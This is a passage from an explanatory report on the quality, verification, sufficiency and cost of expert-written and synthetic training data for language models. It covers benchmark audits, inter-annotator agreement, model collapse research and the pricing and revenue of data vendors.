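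Programming tests have similar faults. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 tasks in which a model has to fix a real software problem, and hidden tests check whether the fix works. OpenAI built the set in 2024 by having three engineers independently review each of 1,699 candidate tasks. Its later audit, *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), covered 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every fault they reported. The audit found serious faults in 59.4% of these tasks. That is about 82 tasks, so at least 16% of the full set is seriously faulty.

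Most of the faulty tasks had tests that were too narrow. In one, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name the task description never mentions, so a working program that uses another name fails immediately. Other tests checked for more than the description asked for. The programmer behind one task had fixed three bugs at once, and the tests check all three, but the description given to the model covers only one.

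OpenAI at first recommended another test, SWE-Bench Pro, as a replacement. It withdrew that advice in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, after estimating that about 30% of the 731 public tasks were broken. Models had reached a pass rate of 80.3% on the full public set. If that estimate is right, they must have passed at least a third of the broken tasks, which can happen when the tests are too lenient or the model guesses what they require.

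### How far the audits apply to training data

The error rate in training data could be lower or higher than in these benchmarks. It could be lower because *Humanity's Last Exam* kept only questions that models failed, and OpenAI audited the part of SWE-bench Verified that its model found hardest. Both choices raise the share of faulty items, as explained earlier. Programmers also wrote the SWE-bench tests to check their own projects, not to grade other people's solutions. The rate could be higher because thousands of people use a popular benchmark and may notice its mistakes, while a training item may have only one reviewer.

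The harm an error does in training also depends on the kind of error. If a programming task is impossible, the model gets stuck and the developer only wastes some computing power. A test that is too lenient is worse because it rewards unfinished work, and a wrong demonstration is worse still because the model learns to copy it.

Intelligent Knowledge, a data vendor, examined two public sets of coding tasks and found an example of a lenient test. One task requires a "dry-run" option, which lets a user preview what a program will do, but the tests never check for it, so a program without the option gets full marks. According to AI Engineering's *Does Synthetic Data Have a Future?*, the vendor judged only about a tenth of the tasks it sampled to be usable. That figure deserves little weight, because the vendor sells expert data and sampled only tasks marked as hard.

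### Measuring agreement

The most direct way to check an expert's work is duplicate labelling, in which a second expert labels the same item without seeing the first one's answer. The share of items they agree on is simple to calculate but easy to misread. In a hypothetical example, two doctors each mark the same 100 chatbot answers as safe or unsafe.

| | Doctor B: safe | Doctor B: unsafe |
|---|---|---|
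| Doctor A: safe | 82 | 8 |
| Doctor A: unsafe | 8 | 2 |

The doctors agree on 84 answers, which sounds good. But each of them calls 90% of the answers safe. If they had given out those verdicts at random, both would have said "safe" 81% of the time and "unsafe" 1% of the time, so they would have agreed on 82%. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this. If $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance, then

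$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.84 - 0.82}{1 - 0.82} \approx 0.11$$

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. If each doctor had called half of the answers unsafe and they had still agreed on 84, kappa would be 0.68. The low value here is a useful warning, because the doctors agreed on only two of the 18 answers that at least one of them considered unsafe.

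However, a fixed kappa threshold is a poor way to compare projects. When unsafe answers are very rare, a few disagreements can pull kappa close to zero even if both doctors are careful. A high kappa doesn't prove that the labels are right either, because two doctors who learned the same outdated guideline will agree, and so will two contributors who consult the same chatbot.

### Mistakes and honest disagreement

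InstructGPT's contractors often disagreed about which response was better, but they were general readers with no answer key. The 15% to 25% disagreement on *Humanity's Last Exam* is more surprising, because each question was meant to have one answer that a specialist could check. Some of the disagreement comes from mistakes and some from real differences of opinion within a profession, and a developer needs to treat the two differently.

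In a process called adjudication, a third expert, often a more senior one, asks both experts for their reasons and can usually tell a mistake from a real disagreement. If a radiologist looks at a scan again and sees that she missed a fracture, the vendor should correct her label. If two oncologists both understand the case and still recommend different treatments, marking only one as right would teach the model to be more certain than the profession is. The question's author could add details until only one treatment makes sense, or the rubric could accept either.

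Preference data can record how experts split. Suppose three of four doctors prefer answer A to answer B. Under the formula for reward models given earlier, a 75% chance of preferring A means that A scores $\ln 3$, or about 1.1 points, higher than B. A developer that recorded only the majority verdict would train the reward model to widen that gap without limit.

Adjudication works best when the first judgments are independent. *Is This Evidence Decision-Critical?* (2026) describes a careful example, using a dataset that pairs each case with a copy in which one piece of evidence has been changed. Three reviewers separately examined 400 random pairs without seeing the expected result, any model's judgment or one another's answers. They learned the intended effect of each edit only after giving a first verdict. They then discussed their disagreements, settled them by rereading the text, and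 recorded their reasons.

The edit had worked as intended in 389 of the 400 pairs (97%). The other 11 were faulty, which suggests about 190 faulty pairs in the full set of 6,913, so correcting only those 11 would leave most of the errors in place. The audit also assumed that the labels on the original cases were correct. The 97% therefore applies only to the edits, and the dataset as a whole could be less accurate.

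Repairs need checking too, because a second expert can replace one error with another. Zhai and colleagues had two teams independently repair each faulty question, first the wording, then the solution, then the answer. Other experts chose between the two versions or combined them. The teams marked a question as beyond repair if fixing it would have changed what it was meant to test.

### Hidden test items and senior review

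Having a second expert do everything doubles the cost. A vendor can instead check each contributor by mixing in a few hidden items whose answers it already knows. A few items quickly expose someone who is guessing, but they are too few to reliably separate good experts from mediocre ones. With ten hidden items, someone who is right 95% of the time has a 40% chance of missing at least one, while someone who is right 80% of the time has an 11% chance of getting them all right. With 100, the first person would miss about five and the second about 20, which is a large enough difference to act on.

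The known answers also have to be right, or the vendor will penalise its best contributors. If it used the released version of *Humanity's Last Exam* as hidden items, a chemist could lose work for correctly answering a question whose listed answer is wrong. A vendor should recheck any hidden item on which several of its strongest contributors give the same supposedly wrong answer.

Hidden items suit work with short answers. There is no single correct way to write a rubric or a long worked solution, so a senior reviewer has to read each one. The vendor can check the reviewers by occasionally planting a fault in a finished item and seeing whether they notice it.

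Even several good reviewers can miss the same fault. Three engineers approved each task in SWE-bench Verified, yet later reviewers found dozens of serious faults. A test that requires one particular function name can look reasonable next to the solution it was written for, but the problem becomes obvious when a different, working solution fails. Reviewers should therefore see several attempts at a task along with the official answer. Models can produce these attempts, which makes the check inexpensive.

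### The order with 5% good data

Inspection also failed in the Beijing order for 100,000 items described earlier, in which students received 1.5 to 3 yuan an item from a budget of 50. According to Z Finance, which credits the trade outlet 硅星人 for the story, the main contractor kept nearly 40% and passed the work on at 30 yuan an item. The next firm kept about half of that and paid 12 to 15 yuan an item to the agents who found the students.

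Buyers can usually inspect only 3% to 5% of a delivery. Some contractors reportedly did careful work on the first 5% of the items and used scripts to fill in the rest. This comes from trade reporting that doesn't name the companies, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the method would work against any buyer that always inspects the beginning of a file.

The buyer's sample was not too small. Even 3% of this order is 3,000 items. If a share $d$ of a large delivery is defective and the buyer checks $n$ items at random, the chance of finding at least one defect is

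$$1 - (1-d)^n$$

If 2% of items were defective, checking 100 at random would find at least one defect 87% of the time. If 95% were defective, checking two would find one 99.7% of the time. Inspection failed because the contractors could predict where the inspectors would look. The buyer should choose the items itself, at random, after the whole delivery has arrived.

It should also sample each subcontractor's work separately, because a random sample of the whole delivery can miss a small group's work. This requires a record of who wrote what, which tends to get lost when data is resold. Caijing's *数采商眼里的具身智能* (2026) describes the same problem in robot training data. Some of that data now sells for a few yuan per hour of recording, after passing through so many firms that nobody can say where it came from or how often it has been resold.

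A buyer shouldn't reject a delivery because of one bad item, since almost any large batch contains some. It can instead decide in advance to accept a batch if a random sample of 100 items has no more than five bad ones. A batch with 2% defects would then pass about 98% of the time, and a batch with 10% defects would fail about 94% of the time. A qualified inspector still has to check the sample, because a general reader may not notice that a fluent legal answer cites the wrong rule.

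If the inspector finds nothing wrong, the true defect rate could still be above zero. In *VeRA* (2026), experts checked 209 new mathematics problems that a system had generated from existing ones and found no errors. Solving $(1-d)^{209} = 0.05$ for the error rate $d$ shows, with 95% confidence, that it was below 1.4%. But problems generated from the same original share the program that calculates their answers, so one bug could make all of them wrong. Counting each of the 149 families only once raises the limit to 2.0%. A buyer should make the same adjustment when one contributor wrote many of the inspected items, because someone who has misunderstood the instructions will repeat the same mistake.

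### Trial training runs

In their survey of model-generated data, Zhang and colleagues note that most studies judge data by how much a model improves after training on it, and they argue for more checking of the data itself. A buyer needs to do both. It is hard to tell from a trial run which items are wrong, but a buyer who only inspects the data can't tell what the model will learn, since even an entirely correct batch can teach it nothing.

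For a trial run, the developer trains two copies of the same model with the same settings, one on the usual data and the other with the new batch replacing an equal amount of that data. Replacing data rather than adding it keeps the second copy from doing better just because it trained on more. Both copies then take the same test. The developer should repeat the comparison a few times, because training involves random choices and two runs on identical data will end with slightly different scores.

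The test has to be large to detect a modest improvement. If both copies really answer a share $p$ of questions correctly and the test has $n$ questions, their scores will usually differ by chance by up to about

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{n}}$$

If two copies of a model each get about 60% right on a 500-question test, the margin of error on the difference between their scores is about 6 percentage points. With 5,000 questions it is about 2 points. Comparing the copies question by question narrows the margin, because both tend to fail the same questions. A trial run can therefore detect a problem as large as the one in the Beijing order, where almost all the data was junk, but it will rarely detect that 2% of the answers in a good batch are wrong.

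Chinese developers increasingly buy data on this basis. 硅星人's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026) reports that they now calculate the return on their purchases, run trials and blacklist suppliers whose data is poor. Others only look through the data or train a very small model on it. Z Finance reports that developers often disagree about whether the same batch is good. Chance may explain some of this, but both sides can also be right. A batch of contract-law questions will help a model that is weak in contract law and do little for one that has already been trained on similar data. For the same reason, a small trial model may improve by learning material that the developer's best model has already learned.

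Vendors can also produce data that performs well in trials but has little other use. Z Finance describes companies that publish a difficult test, wait for developers to worry about their scores, and then sell practice data from the same source as the test. A developer that judged the data by that test would see a large gain. Developers should instead use a private test built from tasks the vendor has never seen.

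### Contributors who use chatbots

If a doctor submits a chatbot's answer as her own, the developer has paid a doctor's rate for something it could have generated itself. Even if the answer is correct, it probably contains nothing the model lacks. If it is wrong, it is likely to contain the kind of error that models usually make, which the doctor was supposed to correct.

Veselovsky and colleagues were investigating in 2023 whether crowdworkers used language models to do their tasks. The practice now affects specialist work too, as the retail expert mentioned earlier illustrates. Some vendors may also be substituting model output for human work. Jinyan Su, a post-training researcher cited by Z Finance, writes that a few leading vendors do hire experts, but that many small start-ups sell almost only synthetic data, which a person has at best glanced at. This is an insider's impression, not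 a measurement. 硅星人 also repeats claims that some vendors put experts' names on synthetic data.

Vendors can forbid chatbots, block copying and pasting, and use time-tracking software to look for long answers that appear within seconds. None of this stops a contributor from reading a chatbot's answer on a phone and typing it in. Vendors may also use software that estimates whether a model wrote a text, but this software can lead to many false accusations.

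In an invented example, a detector flags 80% of AI-written items and wrongly flags 2% of human-written ones. If 100 of 1,000 items are AI-written, it flags 80 of them and 18 human-written ones, so about one accusation in five is false. If only 20 are AI-written, it flags 16 of them and about 20 human-written ones, so most of the accusations are false. With any detector that sometimes flags human work, a more honest workforce means that a larger share of the people accused did nothing wrong.

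A flag should therefore lead to a conversation with the expert rather than automatic termination of the contract. A chemist who wrote her own solution can explain in a few minutes why she rejected the obvious alternative. If she did get some help, the conversation shows whether she understood and checked what she submitted. Tasks that current models fail offer some further protection because a chatbot will often get them wrong too, but this only helps if the reviewer can recognize the wrong answer.

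Sometimes the person doing the work is not the person who passed the screening. For AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers*, reporters went undercover in Facebook and WhatsApp groups where people trade verified accounts for Scale AI's Outlier platform and for similar companies. One man asked a reporter for a Spanish phone number and photo ID to open an account in Spain. He seemed to be in Kenya and used a service that made his internet traffic appear to come from a Spanish home. A second man, in Kenya, told the reporters that he did mathematics, chemistry and biology tasks on a Canadian's account for half the earnings.

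The reporters could not confirm most of what these people told them, and one seller took $100 for an account he never handed over. Outlier says it verifies every contributor's identity, monitors behaviour for fraud and closes suspicious accounts. One account manager complained that Outlier had blocked 40 of his accounts. The hidden workers may be competent, and some probably know the subject better than the account's owner. But the test scores and credentials the vendor holds are the owner's, so the buyer has no way of knowing whether the person doing the work is competent.

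### When the model knows more than the reviewer

Models increasingly write code and solutions in which even specialists struggle to find faults. One response is to give the reviewer a model as an assistant. In an early study, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese and colleagues found that this helps catch bugs. The main danger is that the assistant will also invent faults. Invented faults waste the reviewer's time, and a persuasive one may lead her to change a correct answer.

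OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro is a more recent test of the idea. An automatic filter checked the instructions, tests and models' attempts for all 731 tasks and flagged 286 of them. AI agents then investigated each flagged task several times by running tests and reading the surrounding code, and a researcher made the final decision. Separately, five experienced engineers reviewed each flagged task and had to form their own opinion before seeing the AI analysis. That rule was sensible because people in the fact-checking experiments described earlier easily adopted a model's verdicts.

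The agents and the researcher judged 200 tasks to be broken, and the engineers judged 249 to be. OpenAI reports that "not broken" was never the engineers' most common verdict on a flagged task, so invented faults seem to have been uncommon. The agents more often missed faults than invented them, especially when tests were too lenient. The engineers named lenient tests as the main fault in 9.4% of all the tasks in the set, compared with 4.1% for the agents. This kind of fault does the most harm in training, so relying on agents alone to find it would be a mistake.

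The comparison probably makes the filter look better than it is. The engineers reviewed only tasks that the filter had already flagged, which may have made them more inclined to find problems, and nobody reviewed the other 445 tasks in the same way. A better experiment would mix in some tasks that the filter had passed, without telling the engineers which were which.

Always accepting a reviewer's verdict makes the data worse once the model is more accurate than she is. She can still improve the data if she changes an answer only when she can point to specific evidence against it, such as a failing test, a step that doesn't follow or a source that contradicts it. This works because confirming a particular fault is often much easier than solving the whole problem.

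When a strong model's answer differs from the expert's, that is also a good reason to check the expert's answer. Zhai and colleagues had several models attempt each question eight times and closely examined the questions where the models' answers differed from the official one. They found that models' confidence was strongly associated with whether a question or its answer contained an error, so a developer could use confidence scores to choose which expert answers to recheck.

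Surprising successes should be checked as carefully as failures. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 SWE-bench Verified tasks that the company's reviewers considered almost impossible to solve from the description. In one, the tests required a parameter that the description didn't clearly ask for. The model's reasoning included the software version that had added this parameter, which suggests that the model remembered the project's release notes from training. A reviewer who saw only the passing result would have missed both the faulty task and the apparent recall.

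Some questions remain undecided even after this checking. For each of the 689 uncertain questions in *Humanity's Last Exam*, Zhai and colleagues recorded why it was uncertain and what kind of specialist might resolve it. Some depend on unusual assumptions, and experts still disagreed about others after review. Another general reviewer would help little with any of these. A developer that can't find the right specialist would do better to leave such questions out of training than to guess the answers.

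## How much human data a mostly synthetic mixture needs

Checking expert data this thoroughly takes time, so developers want to know how little of it they need. Ashok and May measured this by replacing human examples with generated ones in stages and training a new model at each stage.

### Replacing human examples in stages

Ashok and May used eight datasets. In four, a model decides whether a passage supports a claim, and in the other four it answers questions about a passage, such as a children's story or a workplace conversation. For each human example, GPT-3.5 wrote a new claim or question about the same passage, with three human examples as a guide. Ashok and May then fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on mixtures of human and synthetic examples, all of the same total size.

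On all eight datasets, performance fell only slightly until 90% of the data was synthetic, then dropped when the last human examples were removed. For the question-answering datasets, the table shows how closely the words in the model's answers matched those in the human answers, on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Dataset | All human | 90% synthetic | All synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoQA | 64.0 | 60.8 | 26.6 |
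| FairyTaleQA | 55.3 | 54.2 | 49.5 |
| QAConv | 51.6 | 50.6 | 45.2 |
| ROPES | 72.7 | 73.0 | 64.9 |

The researchers also looked more closely at the last step. With 5,000 examples in total, replacing 125 synthetic examples with human ones raised these scores by 2.5 to 32 points, depending on the dataset and the run. With 1,000 in total, 25 human examples usually helped.

Part of the large drop on CoQA probably came from answer length. GPT-3.5 wrote longer answers than people did, and a model trained only on those would learn to do the same. When the last human examples were removed, exact matches fell from 36.2% to 13.6%, but a looser score, which checks whether either the model's answer or the reference answer contains the other, stayed at 58.2%. So the human examples may mainly have taught the model how short an answer should be. But on QAConv and ROPES the looser score also fell, by 9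 and 11 points, so the human examples there must have taught something besides length.

Ashok and May also estimated how many extra synthetic examples would do as much good as 200 human ones. They fitted a curve to the scores of models trained only on synthetic data:

$$y = a_0 + a_1 \ln x$$

Here $x$ is the number of synthetic examples and $y$ is the score. They then added 200 human examples to a synthetic set and used the curve to estimate how much synthetic data would give the same score. The median estimate was about 16,900 extra synthetic examples for WANLI, 6,000 for ROPES and 36,900 for FairyTaleQA, but only 236 for FEVER. These estimates are very rough because the curve flattens, so a small change in score corresponds to a large change in data. For example, if ten times as much synthetic data adds one point, a three-point gain from human examples is equivalent to a thousandfold increase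 in synthetic data.

The WANLI estimate is also weak evidence about human writing, because GPT-3 wrote that dataset's examples and people mostly just labelled them. The 200 "human" examples therefore contributed human judgment and careful selection more than human prose.

The 90% mark may not hold for current models. The pattern held when GPT-4 wrote the synthetic data, but today's models write much better examples than GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. The test questions also came from the same datasets as the human training examples, which favours human data. Even the "all synthetic" sets depended on people, who had written many of the passages and the examples that guided GPT-3.5.

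### How rare cases disappear

Ashok and May generated synthetic data only once. If each new model learns from the previous model's output, errors can build up. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues call this *model collapse* in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024). At first, a model loses rare cases. Later, its output varies much less and barely resembles the original data.

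Suppose a hospital has 1,000 patient records, including 200 cases of asthma and one of a rare disease. A model learns these frequencies perfectly and writes 1,000 new records at random. Each later model does the same, learning only from the records the previous model wrote. The chance that the first new set contains no case of the rare disease is $0.999^{1000}$, or about 37%. Once the disease is gone, no later model can bring it back, so the chance that it has vanished rises to about 63% after three rounds and about 84% after ten. Asthma will still be common after ten rounds.

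A larger dataset makes the disease less likely to disappear from the data only if it contains more cases of it. With one case in a million records, the chance of losing the disease in the first round is still 37%. With ten cases, the chance of losing it within ten rounds is 18%.

Real models add further errors because they don't learn frequencies perfectly. Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned a language model with 125 million parameters on Wikipedia articles, had it write continuations of the passages, and trained the next model on those. When they gave the ninth generation a passage about medieval church towers, it produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. They generated text with a method that favours likely wording, which probably made unusual text disappear faster. Performance fell only slightly when they mixed in a random 10% of the original data in each round.

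### Keeping the original data

A developer can keep its old data when it generates more. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) trained small language models on simple children's stories, and in each round they either replaced the data with newly generated stories or added the new stories to it. Error on unseen stories rose from round to round when they replaced the data, but stayed level or fell when they kept everything. The larger amount of data doesn't fully explain the difference, because error still rose, though more slowly, with an equally large set that was entirely synthetic.

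They also proved a result for a simple linear model. Let $E$ be the error of the first model, which learns only from real data. After $n$ rounds, the errors are

$$E_{\text{replace}} = nE, \qquad E_{\text{keep}} = E\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{i^2} \le \frac{\pi^2}{6}E$$

After ten rounds, the squared error is $10E$ if each round's data replaces the earlier data, and $1.55E$ if all the data is kept. When the data is kept, round $i$ supplies only $1/i$ of the training set, so its noise adds $E/i^2$ to the squared error. The original data is a tenth of the mixture after ten rounds, and its share keeps shrinking towards zero. The error still levels off at about $1.64E$, so in this model no minimum percentage of real data is needed to keep it bounded.

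The evidence has two weaknesses. In a test on face images, error kept rising slowly even when the researchers kept all the data, and details such as glasses disappeared. In the language experiment, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the "original" children's stories, so the experiment shows the value of keeping a fixed reference set, regardless of who wrote it.

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, reached a gloomier conclusion. They proved that even 1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its dataset grows. Their proof assumes that the synthetic data is wrong in a consistent way, which more data doesn't correct. In their simplest model, when data is plentiful, the extra error is roughly

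$$p^2 M$$

where $p$ is the synthetic share and $M$ measures how far the synthetic data departs from reality. At 90% synthetic data the extra error is $0.81M$, but at 1% it is only $0.0001M$. The error does stop falling in both cases, but at 1% it stops so close to the best possible value that few developers would notice.

Researchers also use "collapse" to mean different things. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found eight definitions in 28 publications. In one image experiment, error doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. The team that ran it called this collapse because error had risen, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues saw the levelling off as evidence that collapse is avoidable. Schaeffer and colleagues consider a catastrophic decline unlikely but expect some rare cases to disappear. Two of them also worked on the Gerstgrasser study, but their warning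 about rare cases goes against the more reassuring reading of that work.

The larger experiments in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (Kang, Ardalani and colleagues, 2025) had mixed results. They covered more than 1,000 models with up to 3 billion parameters. At large data budgets, models trained on one part rephrased web text and two parts ordinary web text reached the same error 5 to 10 times faster than models trained on ordinary web text alone. Rephrased text alone was no better than ordinary text, but it showed no sign of collapse. Generated textbooks did worse. Mixtures of textbooks and ordinary web text eventually beat ordinary web text alone when textbooks made up one-third of the data, but not when they made up two-thirds. The models were trained on only one round of synthetic data, so the results don't show what would happen over many rounds.

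### Selecting good outputs

None of these experiments removed wrong answers before training. *Beyond Model Collapse* (Feng, Dohmatob et al., 2024) showed that removing them can prevent collapse. In the paper, a small model trained to calculate the eigenvalues of a matrix gave answers accurate to within 1% only 20.2% of the time. When it generated 50 candidate answers to a problem, at least one was accurate 60.4% of the time. The model's own ratings didn't help identify the accurate ones, since the candidate it rated highest was accurate only 19.2% of the time.

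A new model trained on 10 million unfiltered answers did worse than the model that generated them. When a perfect verifier selected the answers, accuracy nearly doubled.

The researchers also proved how good a verifier has to be. Let $t$ be the share of correct answers that it accepts and $f$ the share of wrong ones. Selection works if the generator's error rate is below

$$\frac{t}{t+f}$$

The limit is the point at which half of the accepted answers are correct. For the verifier in the earlier filtering example, which accepts 95% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones, the model reaches that point when about 90% of its answers are wrong. Selection would therefore work on the moderately difficult questions in that example, where the model is wrong 70% of the time, but not on the hard ones, where it is wrong 98% of the time. The proof covers questions with two possible answers and unlimited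 data, so real limits will be less sharp.

In a more realistic test, Feng and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 on an eighth of a large set of news articles with professional summaries, then had it summarise all the articles. They kept the eighth of its summaries that most resembled the professional ones, and a model trained on those beat a model trained on every professional summary. However, this selection didn't save any human writing, because it required a professional summary of every article. Selection by Llama 3 worked about as well as random selection and worse than selection by Llama 2 itself, even though Llama 3 is the better summariser.

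The studies reach different conclusions largely because they make different assumptions.

| Study | What happens to earlier data | Filter | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shumailov and colleagues | replaced, sometimes with 10% of the original mixed in | none | models lose rare cases |
| Gerstgrasser and colleagues | kept | none | error stays below a limit in the linear model |
| Dohmatob and colleagues | fixed ratio of real to synthetic data | none | error stops falling as data grows |
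| Feng and colleagues | synthetic data only | verifier | selection works if the verifier is good enough |

*When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) gives a more general explanation. In its mathematical setting, a model collapses if it learns, directly or through other models, from sources that are not based on stable data. A model trained entirely on synthetic data can remain stable if the model that generated the data learned from stable sources.

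A typical post-training pipeline keeps its human data and filters what it generates, so it is more likely to lose rare cases than to collapse completely. A verifier can reject a wrong diagnosis, but it can't select a disease that never appears in the generated data, and it may reject an unusual case because it looks wrong. A specialist can add these cases back.

### Small curated datasets

Some models have improved greatly after training on very few examples. In 2023, LIMA (short for "less is more for alignment") popularised the idea that a small, carefully chosen set of demonstrations can turn a strong pre-trained model into a good assistant. In 2025, s1 and LIMO extended the idea to reasoning. These gains could come from human writing, careful selection or a strong starting model, and a developer that credits the wrong one will spend money on the wrong thing.

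Human writing can't be the whole explanation for s1, because a model wrote the reasoning in its dataset, according to *Revisiting Complete Reasoning Traces for Post-Training* (2026). *The Challenge of Teaching Reasoning to LLMs Without RL or Distillation* (2025) reports a more direct comparison, in which just 20 worked solutions from a reasoning model, QwQ-32B-Preview, turned Qwen2.5-32B into a reasoning model. Solutions by human annotators didn't work as well, even after several rounds of editing. The two models are closely related, which may have made QwQ's solutions easier to imitate. But the result agrees with the experiments described earlier, in which imitating complete human solutions made a model worse at mathematics.

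In Feng's news test, the same model wrote all the synthetic summaries, so the test isolates the effect of selection. Training on the best summaries clearly beat training on a random sample. When a small curated set does well, that is weak evidence that careful selection helped unless the researchers also test a random set of the same size.

The starting model matters at least as much, since s1 and LIMO only brought out skills their models already had, as Li and colleagues note. Twenty solutions can be enough for a model to learn when to check its work, but they are too few for it to learn a subject like organic chemistry.

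Experts can also put small amounts of work into the verifier instead of demonstrations, as in the 2026 rubric experiments at Surge and Vanguard described earlier.

### Why no single percentage works

The best share of synthetic data varies even within pre-training. Kang and colleagues found that it was about 30% for rephrased web text. In *Continually self-improving AI* (2026), which used a different method of generating text, it was about 12.5% for a 3-billion-parameter model and 25% for a 6-billion-parameter model. Nvidia used over 98% synthetic data in post-training for Nemotron-4. The share can be higher in post-training because the model can draw on knowledge it already has, much of which came from human text in pre-training.

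The human percentage can also change when the human contribution doesn't. If a developer has 125 human examples in a set of 5,000 and adds 500,000 synthetic ones, the human share falls from 2.5% to about 0.02%, but the model still trains on all 125. The percentage doesn't count human work in the source documents, answer keys and rubrics either.

A developer can instead measure what more human data would add. It can keep the synthetic data fixed, add human examples a few hundred at a time, and test each new model on real tasks, with separate scores for rare cases. In arithmetic, where a program can check the answers, the gains may stop once the model has learned the right format. In medicine, they may continue much longer, because verifiers are weaker and doctors know of cases the model has never seen. Human examples that repeat what the model already knows will add little in either field.

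## What expert data costs and what it is worth

A developer that knows how much a batch of human examples improves its model must still decide whether the improvement is worth the price. The price is mostly wages, and it depends on five numbers, one of which is the hourly rate.

### The price of one accepted item

Suppose an expert spends $h$ hours on an item at an hourly rate of $w$, and review adds a share $r$ to that cost. Reviewers accept a share $a$ of the items, and the vendor pays out a share $s$ of its revenue to contributors. The price of one accepted item is then

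$$P = \frac{h\,w\,(1+r)}{a\,s}$$

Suppose an item takes an expert 4 hours at $95 an hour, Mercor's quoted average. Review costs another 25% of the expert's pay, 60% of drafts are accepted, and the vendor pays out two-thirds of what it charges, roughly as Mercor does. (The hours, review cost and acceptance rate are invented.) Each accepted item then costs the buyer about $1,190. Of that, $380 goes to the expert, $95 to the reviewers and $317 to rejected drafts, and the vendor keeps $396.

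The table shows the price when one input changes and the others stay the same.

| Input | Starting value | Range | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours per item | 4 | 1 to 20 | $297 to $5,938 |
| Hourly pay | $95 | $40 to $200 | $500 to $2,500 |
| Review share | 25% | 0% to 100% | $950 to $1,900 |
| Acceptance rate | 60% | 90% to 5% | $792 to $14,250 |
| Payout share | two-thirds | 73% to 44% | $1,084 to $1,799 |

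A 10% change in hours, pay, acceptance or payout moves the price by roughly 10%. Acceptance matters most because it can vary much more than the others, especially in projects that accept only tasks that current models fail. If the vendor doesn't pay for rejected drafts, the price in the first example falls to about $713, and the contributors bear the loss.

The hours of expert work also vary widely. APEX-SWE is a programming test that Mercor built with the coding company Cognition. According to 硅星人, an engineer preparing a single fault-finding task for it has to produce 500 to 1,000 lines of ordinary system logs, 10 to 20 lines of symptoms mixed into them, a chat history, a monitoring system and a reference repair.

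### Market prices

For the research group Epoch AI, Barber and Denain gathered information from 18 people at environment start-ups and model developers around the start of 2026. Several put the usual price of a reinforcement learning task at $200 to $2,000. Especially complex software tasks could cost $20,000, but rarely did. The formula can produce all of these prices with plausible inputs.

The simulated software costs extra. SemiAnalysis, in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, reports that copies of websites often cost about $20,000 each and that OpenAI has bought hundreds. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees mentioned a price of about $300,000 for a good copy of a complex product such as Slack. One copy can support hundreds of tasks. If the cost is spread over 200 tasks, a website copy adds about $100 per task and the Slack copy about $1,500.

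Two founders independently said that exclusive rights cost four to five times as much as a shared licence. A vendor would charge about that multiple if it otherwise expected to sell the same tasks to four or five developers. Under a shared licence, a developer's competitors can train on the same tasks.

Chinese prices have reached similar levels for some kinds of data. Industry insiders told 硅星人 that a record of a user's actions in an app can sell for 1,000 to 3,000 yuan (about $150 to $440), and a full recording of someone doing a piece of work for about 10,000 yuan ($1,500). These are the high prices that sellers cite, and the article gives no average. At that price, a full recording costs 200 times the 50 yuan that the developer paid per item in the Beijing order described earlier.

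### What one purchase might achieve

A result published by Mercor can be used to estimate what such data is worth. EconoTimes reports that Mercor's specialists prepared 1,928 tasks to train Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, an open model from Alibaba. The model's success rate on a separate set of 480 tasks rose from 16.1% to 27.3%. At $1,190 a task, the training tasks would have cost about $2.3 million, or roughly $200,000 for each percentage point gained. Across Barber and Denain's range, the total would be between $386,000 and $3.9 million.

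Whether the data is worth its price depends on how much people use the model. If each extra success earned the developer $10, the data would pay for itself after about 2 million attempts at similar work, excluding computing costs. That is a small number for a popular coding model but a large one for a model that helps with an obscure kind of insurance claim. Mercor chose which result to publish, so a typical purchase may achieve less.

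### Revenue, margins and valuations

Vendors' headline figures include *annualised revenue*, which is usually one month's revenue multiplied by twelve, and valuation, which is the price investors put on the whole company. Most of Mercor's figures come from a financial document that The Information obtained and *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”* (茄子, 2026) summarises. *Startup Ooak says it tops $100m in annualized revenue* (Shao, 2026) reports the newest figure, which comes from Ooak, a Paris start-up that licenses corporate data and builds simulated workplaces.

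| Company | Measure | Amount | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mercor | revenue, first half of 2026 | $614 million | reporting on a financial document |
| Mercor | annualised revenue, June 2026 | over $2 billion | company statement |
| Mercor | valuation, November 2026 | $20 billion | company statement |
| Handshake | annualised AI revenue, April 2026 | nearly $1 billion | reporting from unnamed sources |
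| Handshake | the same, after paying experts | about $300 million | reporting on financial data |
| Surge AI | revenue, 2024 | about $1.2 billion | reporting by Forbes |
| Ooak | annualised revenue, December 2026 | over $100 million | company statement |

Mercor paid about two-thirds of its revenue to contractors. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of the work, rose from about 27% in 2025 to 33% in the second quarter of 2026. 茄子 says revenue in the first half of 2026 was 70% higher than a year earlier and also exceeded Mercor's revenue for all of 2025. These claims are unlikely to both be true. Together they imply revenue of $361 million in the first half of 2025 and less than $253 million in the second half, when Mercor was growing fast. The 70% is probably growth over the whole of 2025.

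Mercor had only just reached the annual rate of $2 billion, which means revenue of about $167 million in June, compared with an average of $89 million a month over the previous five months. Riley (2026), in *Mercor raises $750M at $20B valuation*, traces the $2 billion figure to a post by Foody. The figure is consistent with the $4 million a day that Mercor says it pays contributors, which would imply revenue of about $2.2 billion a year at the same payout share.

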